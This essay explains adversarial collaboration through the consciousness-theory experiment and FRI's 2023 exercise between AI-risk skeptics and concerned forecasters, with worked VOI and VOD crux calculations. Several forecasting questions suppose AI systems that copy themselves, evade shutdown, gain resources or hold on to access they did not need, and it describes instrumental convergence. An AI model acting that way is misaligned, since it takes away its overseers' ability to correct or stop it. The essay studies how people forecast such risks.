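The largest test of the method was about how the brain produces conscious experience. Supporters of integrated information theory, such as Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, think consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and that it is found mainly towards the back of the cortex. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory, such as Stanislas Dehaene, think people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. They think the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to this.

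All three men signed the plan that Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, two years before the results. The two camps and a group of neutral researchers had agreed on three sets of predictions, with criteria for passing or failing:

- **Where the brain holds information about what a person sees.** Workspace supporters expected to find it in the prefrontal cortex. Their opponents expected the back of the cortex to be enough.
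- **What happens while a picture stays in view.** Integrated information supporters expected activity at the back to last as long as the picture. Workspace supporters expected a short burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appeared and another when it vanished.
- **Which regions act together.** Integrated information supporters expected lasting synchrony between areas at the back, and workspace supporters expected a brief link with the prefrontal cortex.

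In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) recruited 256 people and kept supporters of both theories from collecting or analysing the data. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

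The results failed to support some predictions of each theory. The researchers could tell from the electrodes whether someone was looking at a face or an object, with more than 95% accuracy at the back of the cortex and about 70% in the prefrontal cortex, as both camps had allowed. But they could tell which way a face was turned only from activity at the back of the cortex, even though participants plainly saw it. At the back, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture, which was enough for integrated information theory to pass that test. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the pair of bursts that workspace supporters had predicted. The agreed measure of synchrony supported neither camp, though a different measure that the researchers tried afterwards gave results closer to the workspace prediction.

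Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and told readers to weigh the evidence themselves. They reported serious challenges to both theories but no changes of mind, and left each camp to give its own interpretation. They also noted that the experiment had tested claims about brain regions, so supporters could revise those claims and keep the mathematical core of their theory. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper on measuring consciousness, workspace supporters have since published their own interpretation of the data.

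Lucia Melloni, one of the project's leaders, told its funder, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, that participants agree beforehand to change their minds if the results go against them. She said the open question is whether people can do so. The two camps have at least continued testing. Koch, Tononi and the workspace supporter Lionel Naccache all signed *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a plan for experiments on monkeys and mice.

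### What counts as success

If success means that the loser concedes, only the income study comes close, and there both sides were partly wrong. But Mellers and colleagues, who advocate the method, wrote that opponents don't have to end up agreeing. They consider a project successful if it produces surprising results, insightful discussion and new hypotheses to test, as their own project did.

Clark and Philip Tetlock's main argument for the method is that it produces better research. In *Keep your enemies close* (2022), they and two colleagues point out that behavioural scientists have great freedom in how they measure an idea. A researcher can preregister a study and share all the data, yet still choose a definition that protects a favourite theory. Kahneman thought that intuition leads researchers, himself included, to pick experiments likely to support their views without noticing, whereas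 an opponent pushes for the experiments most likely to embarrass them. The University of Pennsylvania's *Adversarial Collaboration Project* therefore asks each participant to check that the other's hypotheses could be proved wrong, that the tests are fair and that the write-up matches the findings.

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked participants about their experience. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects and heard from 29, who had worked on 13 of them. Most said that the work was harder than an ordinary collaboration, but that the research was very good and they would do it again. Serious quarrels were rare. Few had abandoned their original theory, though many understood better when each side's theory held. One said that people don't change their minds much but do become a little more open.

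These answers probably make the method look better than it is. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, so the answers leave out projects that were abandoned. Two of the survey's three authors also promote the method. The survey didn't include a comparison group of opponents who had argued in the ordinary way, so it can't show how much of the better understanding came from working together. Nuance is also an easy standard to meet, since almost any complicated result will give both sides something to qualify.

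### Why it remains rare

Kahneman urged journal editors to make critics and their targets try to explore their differences constructively before publishing. In a thread that Lee Jussim reproduced in *Adversarial Collaborations*, Clark complained that such procedures were still rare 21 years later. She and her colleagues have listed 60 debates in the behavioural sciences that they think would benefit from adversarial collaboration.

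One reason is the time and stress involved. Several of the people Isch and colleagues surveyed described long negotiations over methods, and one junior researcher had been anxious about facing an opponent roughly ten times more accomplished. Kahneman spent six or seven years on a joint paper with Gary Klein, who admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted. Through discussion, without an experiment, they agreed on three conditions under which people should trust an expert's intuition. They also became close friends. But each still enjoyed stories in which the other's heroes looked foolish, and Klein remained an admirer of expert intuition while Kahneman remained a critic.

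Opponents may also refuse. When two friends wrote an aggressive comment on one of Kahneman's papers, he suggested a joint project. They turned him down, and one of them said a controversy would be more interesting, though they later agreed to write a joint piece on where they agreed and differed. Colleagues on both sides objected to his work with Klein. People who take part may therefore be unusually open to their opponents, which makes the published record a poor guide to what would happen if editors made the method compulsory.

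The hardest objection to answer is still that people explain away results that go against them, as Kahneman concluded from his experiments with Treisman. He came to think that people almost never change their minds about anything important, and he expected even successful collaborations to convert few of them. Written predictions make these explanations easier to spot, and a second experiment can test them, but neither forces anyone to accept the result.

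### Forecasts for 2100

These remedies depend on getting results soon. Hertwig and Kahneman had results once students filled in a questionnaire, and could design the next experiment around their objections to those results. Killingsworth already had his data. The consciousness researchers needed years, but existing instruments could record the brain activity that both camps had made claims about. Even Kahneman and Klein were arguing about experts whose successes and failures people could already observe.

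Suppose instead that one person puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and another puts it at 0.1%. They would have to wait more than seventy years for the answer, and if the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to settle the disagreement. If no catastrophe happened, the result would favour the sceptic by odds of only about five to four, because the sceptic gave that outcome a probability of 99.9% and the worried person gave it 80%, and they couldn't repeat the century to gather more evidence.

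They could look for an earlier test, but as the 2022 tournament showed, people can differ widely about 2100 and hardly at all about the next few years. An experiment like Ruth and Omar's could give a result within months, but if the loser objected that later systems would behave differently, nobody could test that until those systems existed. In the 2023 exercise, Rosenberg and colleagues asked for questions that would have answers by 2030, and one of the best questions participants found could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

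## The 2023 exercise: who took part, what they did and how far they moved

From 1 April to 31 May 2023, FRI paid 22 people to argue with each other and look for cruxes together. Eleven doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and 11 thought it quite possible. The two groups ended almost as far apart as they had begun. Rosenberg and his co-authors announced the findings in March 2024 in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, a summary on LessWrong that accompanied the full report. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

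### The two groups

FRI called the doubters "skeptics" and the others "concerned". Rosenberg and colleagues chose the skeptics from participants in the 2022 tournament who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, picking those whose written reasoning and cooperative manner had stood out. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

The organisers wanted the concerned group to be people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They began with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew the subject well. Several of those chosen also had strong public records in short-run forecasting, so the exercise didn't simply set good forecasters against experts.

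Many of the skeptics took the danger seriously. One of them, Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". (All the names are aliases, which begin with letters from A to K for skeptics and from P to Z for concerned participants.) Another skeptic thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

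It is hard to generalise from the participants because of how FRI chose them. The skeptics could already have argued about AI with worried experts in 2022, so they may have been harder to move than superforecasters who were new to the subject. The concerned group came partly through the contacts of one funder, Open Philanthropy, whose staff also suggested the skeptics' reading and supplied a speaker. Its researchers would also have a say in the outcome, because AI would count as the cause of a catastrophe only if more than 80% of a panel of them believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. Still, critics complained that the 2022 tournament lacked people who could argue well for concern, and asking an organisation that knew the field was a sensible way to find some.

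### Eight weeks of argument

To prepare, the skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on existential risk from AI. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions where they could question specialists from the AI company DeepMind, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Open Philanthropy. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no equivalent course for the concerned group, for example on how past predictions about new technologies had turned out. The programme was therefore a better test of whether learning the other side's case would change the skeptics' minds than of whether it would change the concerned group's.

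FRI asked participants for three to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours in all, the most FRI would pay for, while the median concerned participant worked 31, not far above the minimum of 24. The skeptics had extra reading, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts. They were more likely to meet deadlines and communicated more by email, so the researchers wondered whether they were more conscientious. Some early readers of the report suggested that the concerned participants might be more open to new experiences, but nobody measured either trait.

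Most of the discussion took place on an online forum that FRI set up for the project. Moderators opened threads on the main points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when exchanges turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then tried to come up with cruxes, much as a pair would in double crux. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls.

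Participants and researchers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers also considered some that AI experts had proposed for another FRI project. Every two weeks the researchers chose about 11 of the most promising, quickly worded them as forecasting questions, and asked everyone to spend about ten minutes on each. This produced 33 quick questions. The researchers then worded the best ideas more rigorously as four in-depth questions, on which participants spent about an hour each and wrote out their reasons. Three of the four would have answers by 2030, and the fourth was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070.

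Conditional forecasts served the same purpose as written predictions in Kahneman's protocol. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers used these answers and each participant's overall forecast to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

Some answers were inconsistent. For example, a participant who puts catastrophe at 1% can't also see a 10% chance of an event that would raise it to 50%, because that possibility alone contributes 5%. The researchers asked people to revise such answers, then dropped 13 of the 647 sets of forecasts (2%). Six were still inconsistent, and seven implied a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, which the researchers took to be mistakes. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, and several participants said that theirs were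 highly speculative.

### The movement, on two scales

At the start and end of the project, the participants' forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were:

| Group | When | Median | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | Start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% | 3% |
| Skeptics | End | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% | 2% |
| Concerned | Start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% | 65% |
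| Concerned | End | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% | 55% |

By the end, the most worried skeptic and the least worried member of the concerned group were less than half a point apart, while estimates within the concerned group spanned more than 50 points. The gap between the medians therefore shows how far apart typical members of the two groups were, but some pairs from opposite groups disagreed much less.

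The strict definition of existential catastrophe explains only part of the gap. Skeptics often said that it would be hard for an AI to kill everyone, so the researchers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance, about ten times the chance they gave an existential catastrophe, but the median concerned participant gave it a 32% chance.

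The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, and almost all of the movement came from the concerned group. However, large relative changes near zero look small when measured in percentage points. A skeptic who doubled a forecast of 0.1% would have narrowed the gap by only a tenth of a point, even if that person had rethought the whole subject.

A scale called log-odds gives more weight to differences between small probabilities than percentage points do. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 25% means odds of one to three and 20% means odds of one to four. Under Bayes' rule, which describes how a consistent reasoner responds to evidence, a piece of evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, wherever they start, as long as they agree on how strong it is. Evidence that took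 one person from 0.1% to 1% would take another from 25% to 77%. Taking the logarithm of the odds turns multiplication into addition, so the same evidence moves both people the same distance. The distance between two people on this scale is therefore the amount of evidence needed to bring one to the other's view.

The median concerned participant's odds were 333 times the median skeptic's at the start and 208 times at the end. If each factor of ten counts as one step, the gap shrank from 2.52 steps to 2.32, a fall of only 8%. The median skeptic's rise from 0.10% to 0.12% accounts for nearly two-fifths of that fall.

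The result also depends on which average is used:

| Gap between the groups | Start | End | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians, in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
| Means, in percentage points | 27.9 | 23.3 | 16% |
| Medians, in factors of ten (log-odds) | 2.52 | 2.32 | 8% |
| Means, in factors of ten (log-odds) | 1.86 | 1.83 | 2% |

The means moved less because the skeptics' mean fell, away from their opponents' mean, while their median rose. Percentage points are useful for deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, because the expected loss is proportional to its probability. Log-odds are a better measure of whether people persuaded each other. Rosenberg and colleagues also use a logarithmic scale to measure cruxes, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

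### Who changed their forecast, and why

Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and regulators were beginning to react. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or halt in research now looked more likely, and mentioned a public statement by most of the field's leading figures. Another went from 25% to 20% because the right people were taking the risk even more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18%.

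These three participants account for most of the group's movement. The 11 forecasts fell by about 51 points in total. The participant who halved their forecast accounted for 30 of those points, and the other two for eight. Of the remaining three who moved, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, another now thought an AI takeover was somewhat more likely to stop short of existential catastrophe, and the last gave no reason.

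The reasons participants gave for changing their forecasts don't cleanly separate the effect of the news from the effect of the discussions. The participant who went from 21% to 18% wrote that the change came mainly from thinking harder about regulation, which had not really been part of the original forecast. Skeptics had argued that society would respond to the danger, and one of them, Blake, thought the concerned participants underrated humanity's collective sense of self-preservation. So some concerned participants changed their forecasts for a reason the skeptics had been giving. We can't tell from their answers whether the news alone would have led them to the same conclusion. FRI could have learned more by asking a similar group for forecasts in April and again in June, without bringing its members together.

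In their conditional forecasts, concerned participants often said that their view of the risk would hardly change if governments adopted particular policies. Yet a few changed their forecasts substantially after news that policymakers had merely begun to pay attention. Rosenberg and colleagues list this among the reasons to doubt that people will respond to events as they say they will.

Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one raised theirs only to correct a typing error. One who raised their forecast had begun to worry about a period when AIs were gaining control over humans but were not yet clearly superior, since that rivalry might lead to conflict. Another went from 0.05% to 0.07% after reflecting that 77 years is a very long time to forecast with certainty, but still rejected the idea of an AI that consumes the earth in pursuit of some trivial goal. A participant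 who had earlier lowered their forecast doubled it because most of the others' forecasts were higher.

The most unusual reason for changing a forecast came from a skeptic who started at 0.000001%. On a call, this participant guessed that events in the next seven years had about a 50% chance of changing their forecast, almost certainly upwards. But people with consistent beliefs can't expect their forecasts to rise on average, so the current number had to be too low. The participant raised it tenfold, and later tenfold again, this time with "very little in the way of logic". The total change was only about one ten-thousandth of a percentage point, but it multiplied the odds by about 100. In log-odds, that is much larger than the concerned participant's fall from 60% to 30%, which reduced the odds by a factor of 3.5.

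Some skeptics lowered their forecasts after looking more closely at the question. While preparing for a call, one worked out that the economic collapse in FRI's definition would mean the death of at least 85% of the population, and cut their forecast from 0.3% to 0.2%. Another became less worried because AI developers were growing more secretive and governments seemed likely to restrict the technology, both of which might cause it to stagnate. The prospect of regulation also reassured several people in the concerned group. News that lowers both groups' forecasts may reduce the gap in percentage points without reducing the ratio between their odds.

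### Whether each side understood the other

At the end of the project, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. They sorted the answers into themes and compared each group's account of its own case with its opponents' account. The arguments for low risk came out like this:

| Skeptics on their own case | Concerned participants on the skeptics' case |
|---|---|
| Many things would all have to go wrong in a short time | Extinction would require several things, many of them unprecedented, to go wrong |
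| Killing everyone is hard, even for an AI that kills many people | Killing everyone is hard, even if killing many people is not |
| Theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples | The arguments for risk are mostly theoretical |
| People will probably solve alignment and control | People may be able to stop dangerous AIs, as they have controlled other dangerous technologies |
| There is too little evidence that AIs will want to harm large numbers of people | No separate theme |
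| 2100 is too soon for AIs that dangerous | No separate theme |

The skeptics did about as well at stating the concerned group's case. Like the concerned, they wrote that recent progress had been fast, that alignment was technically hard, that commercial incentives discouraged caution, and that past frequencies were a poor guide to something so new. They also recognised the argument from instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Blake, writing as an opponent, complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" towards this argument.

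Rosenberg and colleagues conclude from this that misunderstanding was not the main reason for the disagreement. The comparison supports that, with some qualifications. The concerned group's summary left out two themes, which are close to what the researchers identify as major sources of disagreement, namely how soon AI will far surpass humans and whether it will acquire goals that lead it to kill them. Individual concerned participants did touch on both. Zoe, for instance, wrote that killing everyone would probably require an AI that actively wanted to. But the group gave more prominence to other objections.

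The skeptics were also much more likely than the concerned to choose the argument that people should be very cautious about extremely dangerous scenarios even if they are unlikely. That is a good reason to take precautions, but someone can accept it completely and still forecast 0.1%, so it doesn't explain why anyone would forecast as high as 25%.

A concerned participant called Teshi gave perhaps the clearest account of both sides. Skeptics, Teshi wrote, list the events that must happen for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities. If four events are needed and each has a 20% chance given the ones before it, the probability of extinction is 0.16%. The concerned instead list what must happen for humanity to survive. If three events are needed and each has a 90% chance, the probability of survival is about 73%, which leaves 27% for extinction. These illustrative figures happen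 to be close to the two groups' medians. Several skeptics described their own reasoning in the same way, so Teshi had understood them, but that gave Teshi no reason to adopt their approach.

The test was also fairly easy to pass, since most attentive people could name three arguments they had heard repeatedly over eight weeks of discussion. The researchers themselves judged how closely the summaries resembled the other side's arguments. They could instead have mixed the summaries with statements by real supporters of each view and asked other supporters to tell them apart. They acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarise an argument, and that it may take longer to achieve.

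FRI asked participants what they thought of the other group, but not whether that group had understood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned participants, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some people added that their opponents misunderstood their arguments or had the facts wrong. People can enjoy talking to someone who has misunderstood them, so the ratings are better evidence that the groups were polite to each other than that they understood each other.

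### Answering the critics of the tournament

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know whether the two sides in 2022 had kept disagreeing because they had not engaged with each other properly. They quote Damien Laird, a participant, who noticed that his team's discussions faded as the tournament went on. Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament*, blamed the superforecasters' unfamiliarity with the arguments, while other readers suspected the experts of spending too much time with people who shared their outlook.

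The new exercise addressed many of these objections. Every participant spent at least 25 hours on one subject, skeptics read the case for concern and questioned specialists about it, and moderators kept the two sides talking. In their report's summary, the researchers call the result "moderate evidence" against the idea that poor engagement explains the disagreement, but in the conclusion they call it "strong evidence".

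"Moderate" seems the better description. The exercise is strong evidence against the simplest version of Alexander's explanation, in which superforecasters would become much more worried once they heard a competent case. It is less informative about whether a longer or more intense effort would work, and the researchers ask whether a smaller group that got on well, met in person and had research assistants would do better. With only 11 people on each side, swapping a few participants could also have changed the medians noticeably.

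Another of Alexander's observations about the tournament fits the 2023 result better. The two groups had agreed where there was clear past data, as on climate change, and disagreed about unprecedented events, such as a global nuclear war or a catastrophe caused by AI. More discussion could familiarise the skeptics with an argument, but it could not provide past data on such events.

Karger defended setting experts' and forecasters' numbers side by side even though both might be wrong. He told Rodriguez and Harris that policy debates already assume the risks are large enough to matter, but the people taking part rarely say what probability they are starting from. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours led its newsletter *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) with the point that even some skeptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. Over that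 period, the median skeptic in FRI's exercise put the chance of severe harm from AI, including outcomes less extreme than extinction, at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%.

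## Measuring how far a question would move or reconcile two forecasters

To compare about 250 candidate cruxes, FRI used participants' conditional forecasts to calculate two quantities. Value of information (VOI) is how much one person expects to learn about the ultimate question, *U*, from the answer to a candidate crux. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much closer two people's forecasts of *U* should get once they both know that answer.

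### What one person expects to learn

VOI starts from a common way of marking forecasts, the log score. A forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened, so a perfect score is zero and all others are negative. Someone who puts *U* at 20% will score −0.70 if the catastrophe happens, which is the base-10 logarithm of 0.2, and −0.10 if it doesn't. Since she thinks the first outcome has a 20% chance and the second 80%, she expects to score about −0.217. Without its minus sign, this expected penalty is called entropy, and it measures how uncertain she is:

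H(p) = −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero for someone who is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.301 at 50%. VOI is the amount by which a forecaster expects her entropy to fall when she learns the answer to *C*:

VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))]

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts *U* at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. She will move to 28% if that happens and to 15.7% if it doesn't. Her entropy is 0.2173 now, and would be 0.2575 after a yes and 0.1887 after a no. Weighted by her probabilities, the two later entropies average 0.2128, so the VOI is 0.2173 − 0.2128, or about 0.0045.

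Alice would be more uncertain after a yes than she is now, because 28% is closer to 50% than 20% is. She would still have learned something, since she would think her old forecast was wrong. This is easier to see with Rosenberg and colleagues' own formula, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here, the divergence is how much Alice would expect her log score to improve if she replaced her old forecast with the new one, assuming the new one is right. The improvement is 0.0080 after a yes and 0.0027 after a no, and the weighted average is again 0.0045. The two formulas always agree for consistent forecasts.

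The choice of measure affects which questions look like good cruxes. The first section of this account described a forecaster who puts *U* at 10% and considers three questions. Their VOI, and how far each would move her on average, are:

| Question | Average movement | VOI |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss that would take her to 18% or 2% | 8 points | 0.0175 |
| A coin toss that would take her to 10.5% or 9.5% | 0.5 points | 0.00006 |
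| One chance in a thousand of taking her to 90% | 0.16 points | 0.0008 |

The strong crux is far ahead on both measures. The red flag, the very unlikely event that would take her to 90%, would move her fewer percentage points on average than the weak coin toss, but it has more than ten times the VOI because VOI gives extra weight to large changes of mind.

The name "value of information" (VOI) can also mislead readers who know it from decision theory. There, value of information methods estimate the expected value of getting more information of a particular kind, as Jackson (2024) explains in *voi for Value of Information calculation*. That value usually comes from making better decisions, so information that could not change anyone's decision is worth nothing. FRI's measure doesn't take decisions into account, so Alice's question has the same VOI whether her new forecast would lead her to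 change careers or do nothing.

### Why the skeptics had so little to learn

The most informative possible question is *U* itself, because the answer would remove all of a forecaster's uncertainty. The largest possible VOI is therefore the entropy of the current forecast. This is 0.244 at 25%, the concerned group's starting median, but only 0.0034 at 0.1%, the skeptics' starting median, which is about 70 times less. The skeptics' maximum is so low because a forecaster at 0.1% is already nearly sure, and learning the answer would almost certainly confirm what they believe.

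The same limit applies to questions less informative than an oracle. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of moving to 1%. Suppose this person gives some event a 1% chance and would raise their risk estimate to 1% if it happened. That would be a tenfold increase, yet the VOI is only 0.00006, about a seventieth of Alice's.

Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also report VOI as a percent of maximum (POM), which is a question's VOI divided by the VOI of learning the answer to *U*. On this scale, the skeptic's question scores 1.8% and Alice's 2.1%, so each would remove about a fiftieth of the person's uncertainty.

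The researchers chose a log measure to give more weight to changes near zero, and percent of maximum adds to that effect. By Kullback–Leibler divergence alone, a move from 15% to 18% still counts for nearly nine times as much as one from 0.1% to 0.2%, compared with 30 times as much in percentage points. Dividing by the maximum, which is the forecaster's original uncertainty, reverses the order. The move from 0.1% to 0.2% then comes to 4.9% of the maximum, and the move from 15% to 18% comes to 0.8%.

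A question can be worth a small percentage of the maximum even if its answer would change a forecaster's mind a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. The participant would drop to about 6% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, yet the question is worth only about 5% of the maximum. For a skeptic who puts the risk at 1%, also gives an event a 20% chance, and would move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't, the question is worth about 9.5%.

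These percentages help compare how open two people are to evidence, but they don't measure how much the evidence matters to anyone else. A question that removes a tenth of a skeptic's uncertainty might move their forecast from 0.1% to 0.3%. A government deciding how much to spend on safety might care more about a question that removes a fiftieth of Alice's uncertainty.

### How much a question would reconcile two people

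To calculate VOD, the researchers first need a number for how much two people disagree. They ask how much the first person's expected log score would improve by switching to the second person's forecast, if the second person is right. They then ask the same thing the other way round and add the two answers. The sum simplifies to

Disagreement = (difference in probability) × (difference in log-odds)

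These are the two scales that gave such different impressions of how far the groups had moved. If one person says 0.0001% and another says 0.1%, their odds differ by a factor of a thousand but their probabilities differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, so their disagreement is 0.003. Two people at 40% and 60% have a disagreement of 0.07, although their odds differ by a factor of just over two.

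VOD is the disagreement now, minus the disagreement expected after *C* has an answer:

VOD = D(now) − [P(C) × D(if C) + P(not C) × D(if not C)]

But two people who disagree about *U* often disagree about *C* as well, and the formula takes only one probability of *C*. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two people's probabilities by multiplying their odds and taking the square root. For example, odds of one to four and one to one combine to one to two, which is a probability of 33%.

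The researchers call a question a convergent crux if its VOD is positive, since the two people should disagree less once they know the answer, and a divergent crux if its VOD is negative. Divergence can arise when the answer would change only one person's forecast. Suppose a worried forecaster hopes for some good news and would become a little more worried without it, while her opponent doubts it will come and would ignore it. Their combined odds make the news less likely than she thinks, so the calculation predicts that she will become more worried and the gap will widen.

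The answer to one question can reconcile two people without settling the main question. Ruth thinks there is a 70% chance that AI agents would hold on to access they did not need, and Omar thinks there is a 30% chance. If they learned whether training could remove the habit, both would move to 90% or both to 10%, depending on the answer. Their disagreement would vanish, so the VOD is 100% of its maximum. But neither would be certain about the agents, so the VOI is 47% of the maximum for each of them.

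### Blake and Yael

Real pairs of forecasters fell far short of this. For one of the best convergent cruxes, participants forecast whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar project would conclude that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a controlled setting. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

FRI calculated the VOD of this question for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The pair in the middle, measured by percent of maximum, were Blake, a skeptic who put existential catastrophe at 0.20%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%. Blake gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and Yael gave 31.5%. Their forecasts of catastrophe, and the disagreement calculated from them, were:

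| | Now | If evaluators find the abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Gap in factors of ten (log-odds) | 2.17 | 2.30 | 2.09 |
| Disagreement | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

Both would become more worried after a yes and less worried after a no, but Blake's forecast would barely change. Their forecasts would therefore be further apart after a yes and closer together after a no.

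Blake's odds on a yes are about 0.18 to one and Yael's are about 0.46 to one. Their combined odds are 0.28 to one, a probability of about 22%. Weighting the two possible disagreements by this figure gives

0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 = 0.466

This is 0.026 less than the current disagreement of 0.493, a reduction of 5.35%. An ideal question would eliminate the disagreement entirely, so 5.35% is also the question's percent of maximum.

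Rosenberg and colleagues convert the result back into percentage points and report an expected gap of 21.48. They seem to have taken 5.35% off the original 22.7. But the 5.35% is a reduction in a measure of disagreement that combines probability with log-odds, so it doesn't carry over directly to a gap in points. Averaging the two possible gaps with the same weights gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of one point, or 4.6%. The difference is small, but the published figure is best treated as approximate.

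### Where the predicted agreement comes from

The combined probability of 22% belongs to neither Blake nor Yael. If each uses their own probability instead, they get different predictions:

| Whose probability of a yes | Probability | Expected gap in points | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's | 15% | 20.9 | Falls by about 10% |
| The two combined | 22% | 21.7 | Falls by 5.35% |
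| Yael's | 31.5% | 22.7 | Hardly changes |

Yael expects no convergence. A yes would raise Yael's forecast by 7.6 points and a no would lower it by 3.5, but these changes cancel out when weighted by Yael's probabilities for each answer. Yael also expects Blake's forecast to move by at most a tiny fraction of a point.

Blake expects the gap to shrink because Blake thinks Yael has overestimated the chance that evaluators will find these abilities. Blake thinks 2030 will most likely pass without such a finding, which would make Yael less worried. Averaged over both answers, Blake expects Yael's forecast to fall to about 21.1%. The predicted narrowing of 5.35% is about midway between Blake's expectation, which is roughly twice that, and Yael's expectation of no narrowing.

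The same is true of every convergent crux. If two people agree exactly on how likely *C* is, each expects their own forecast to stay the same on average, and the other's too, because they use the same probabilities. The expected gap in percentage points therefore can't shrink, but it can grow if one of the answers would make the less worried person the more worried one. The same holds for FRI's measure of disagreement, so VOD can be positive only when two people differ about *C*. Sabien's definition of a double crux also requires the two people to disagree about B as well as about A.

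A positive VOD is therefore partly a prediction that someone will be surprised. Rosenberg and colleagues explored this with another version of VOI that combines one group's conditional forecasts with the other group's probabilities for *C*. It estimates how much the second group should expect the first to learn. For the question about METR, the skeptics' median VOI is about 120 times as large with the concerned group's probabilities as with their own. The skeptics said they would become more worried if evaluators found these abilities, but most thought this was very unlikely. The researchers suggest that such a large difference is an opportunity for one side to bet that the other will be more surprised than it expects.

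### What "conditional on" means

All these calculations depend on people's forecasts of what they would think in circumstances that have not arisen. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they often find such forecasts difficult to make, and that there is little evidence on whether anyone makes them accurately.

Some of the difficulty comes from ambiguous wording. FRI asked participants for the probability of existential catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively". A participant could take this as a question about cause and effect, and estimate how the event would change the risk if everything else stayed the same. Or they could take it as a question about evidence, and consider everything they could infer about the world from the event having happened.

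The two readings can give opposite answers. Suppose the question is whether the US government will adopt a set of AI regulations by 2030. The regulations might make AI safer, but their adoption might also mean that AI had developed in ways alarming enough to force Congress to act. Someone could therefore believe that the regulations would help and still think catastrophe more likely in a world with them than in one without.

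Judging from participants' written reasons, the researchers think most gave the evidential answer. Ume, a concerned participant, for example, put existential catastrophe at 60%, but said the figure would drop to 3% if evaluators found the abilities in the METR question. Ume doubted that anyone would risk testing a powerful misaligned system in open conditions, and thought a system that openly demonstrated such abilities would most likely be aligned. Ume would therefore take the demonstration as evidence that the world was already fairly safe, not as something that made AI safer.

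The evidential reading is the right one for VOI and VOD because both measure what people learn from an answer. But it means nobody can use these forecasts to decide which policies would reduce the risk. A policy that participants associated with higher risk might still be a good idea.

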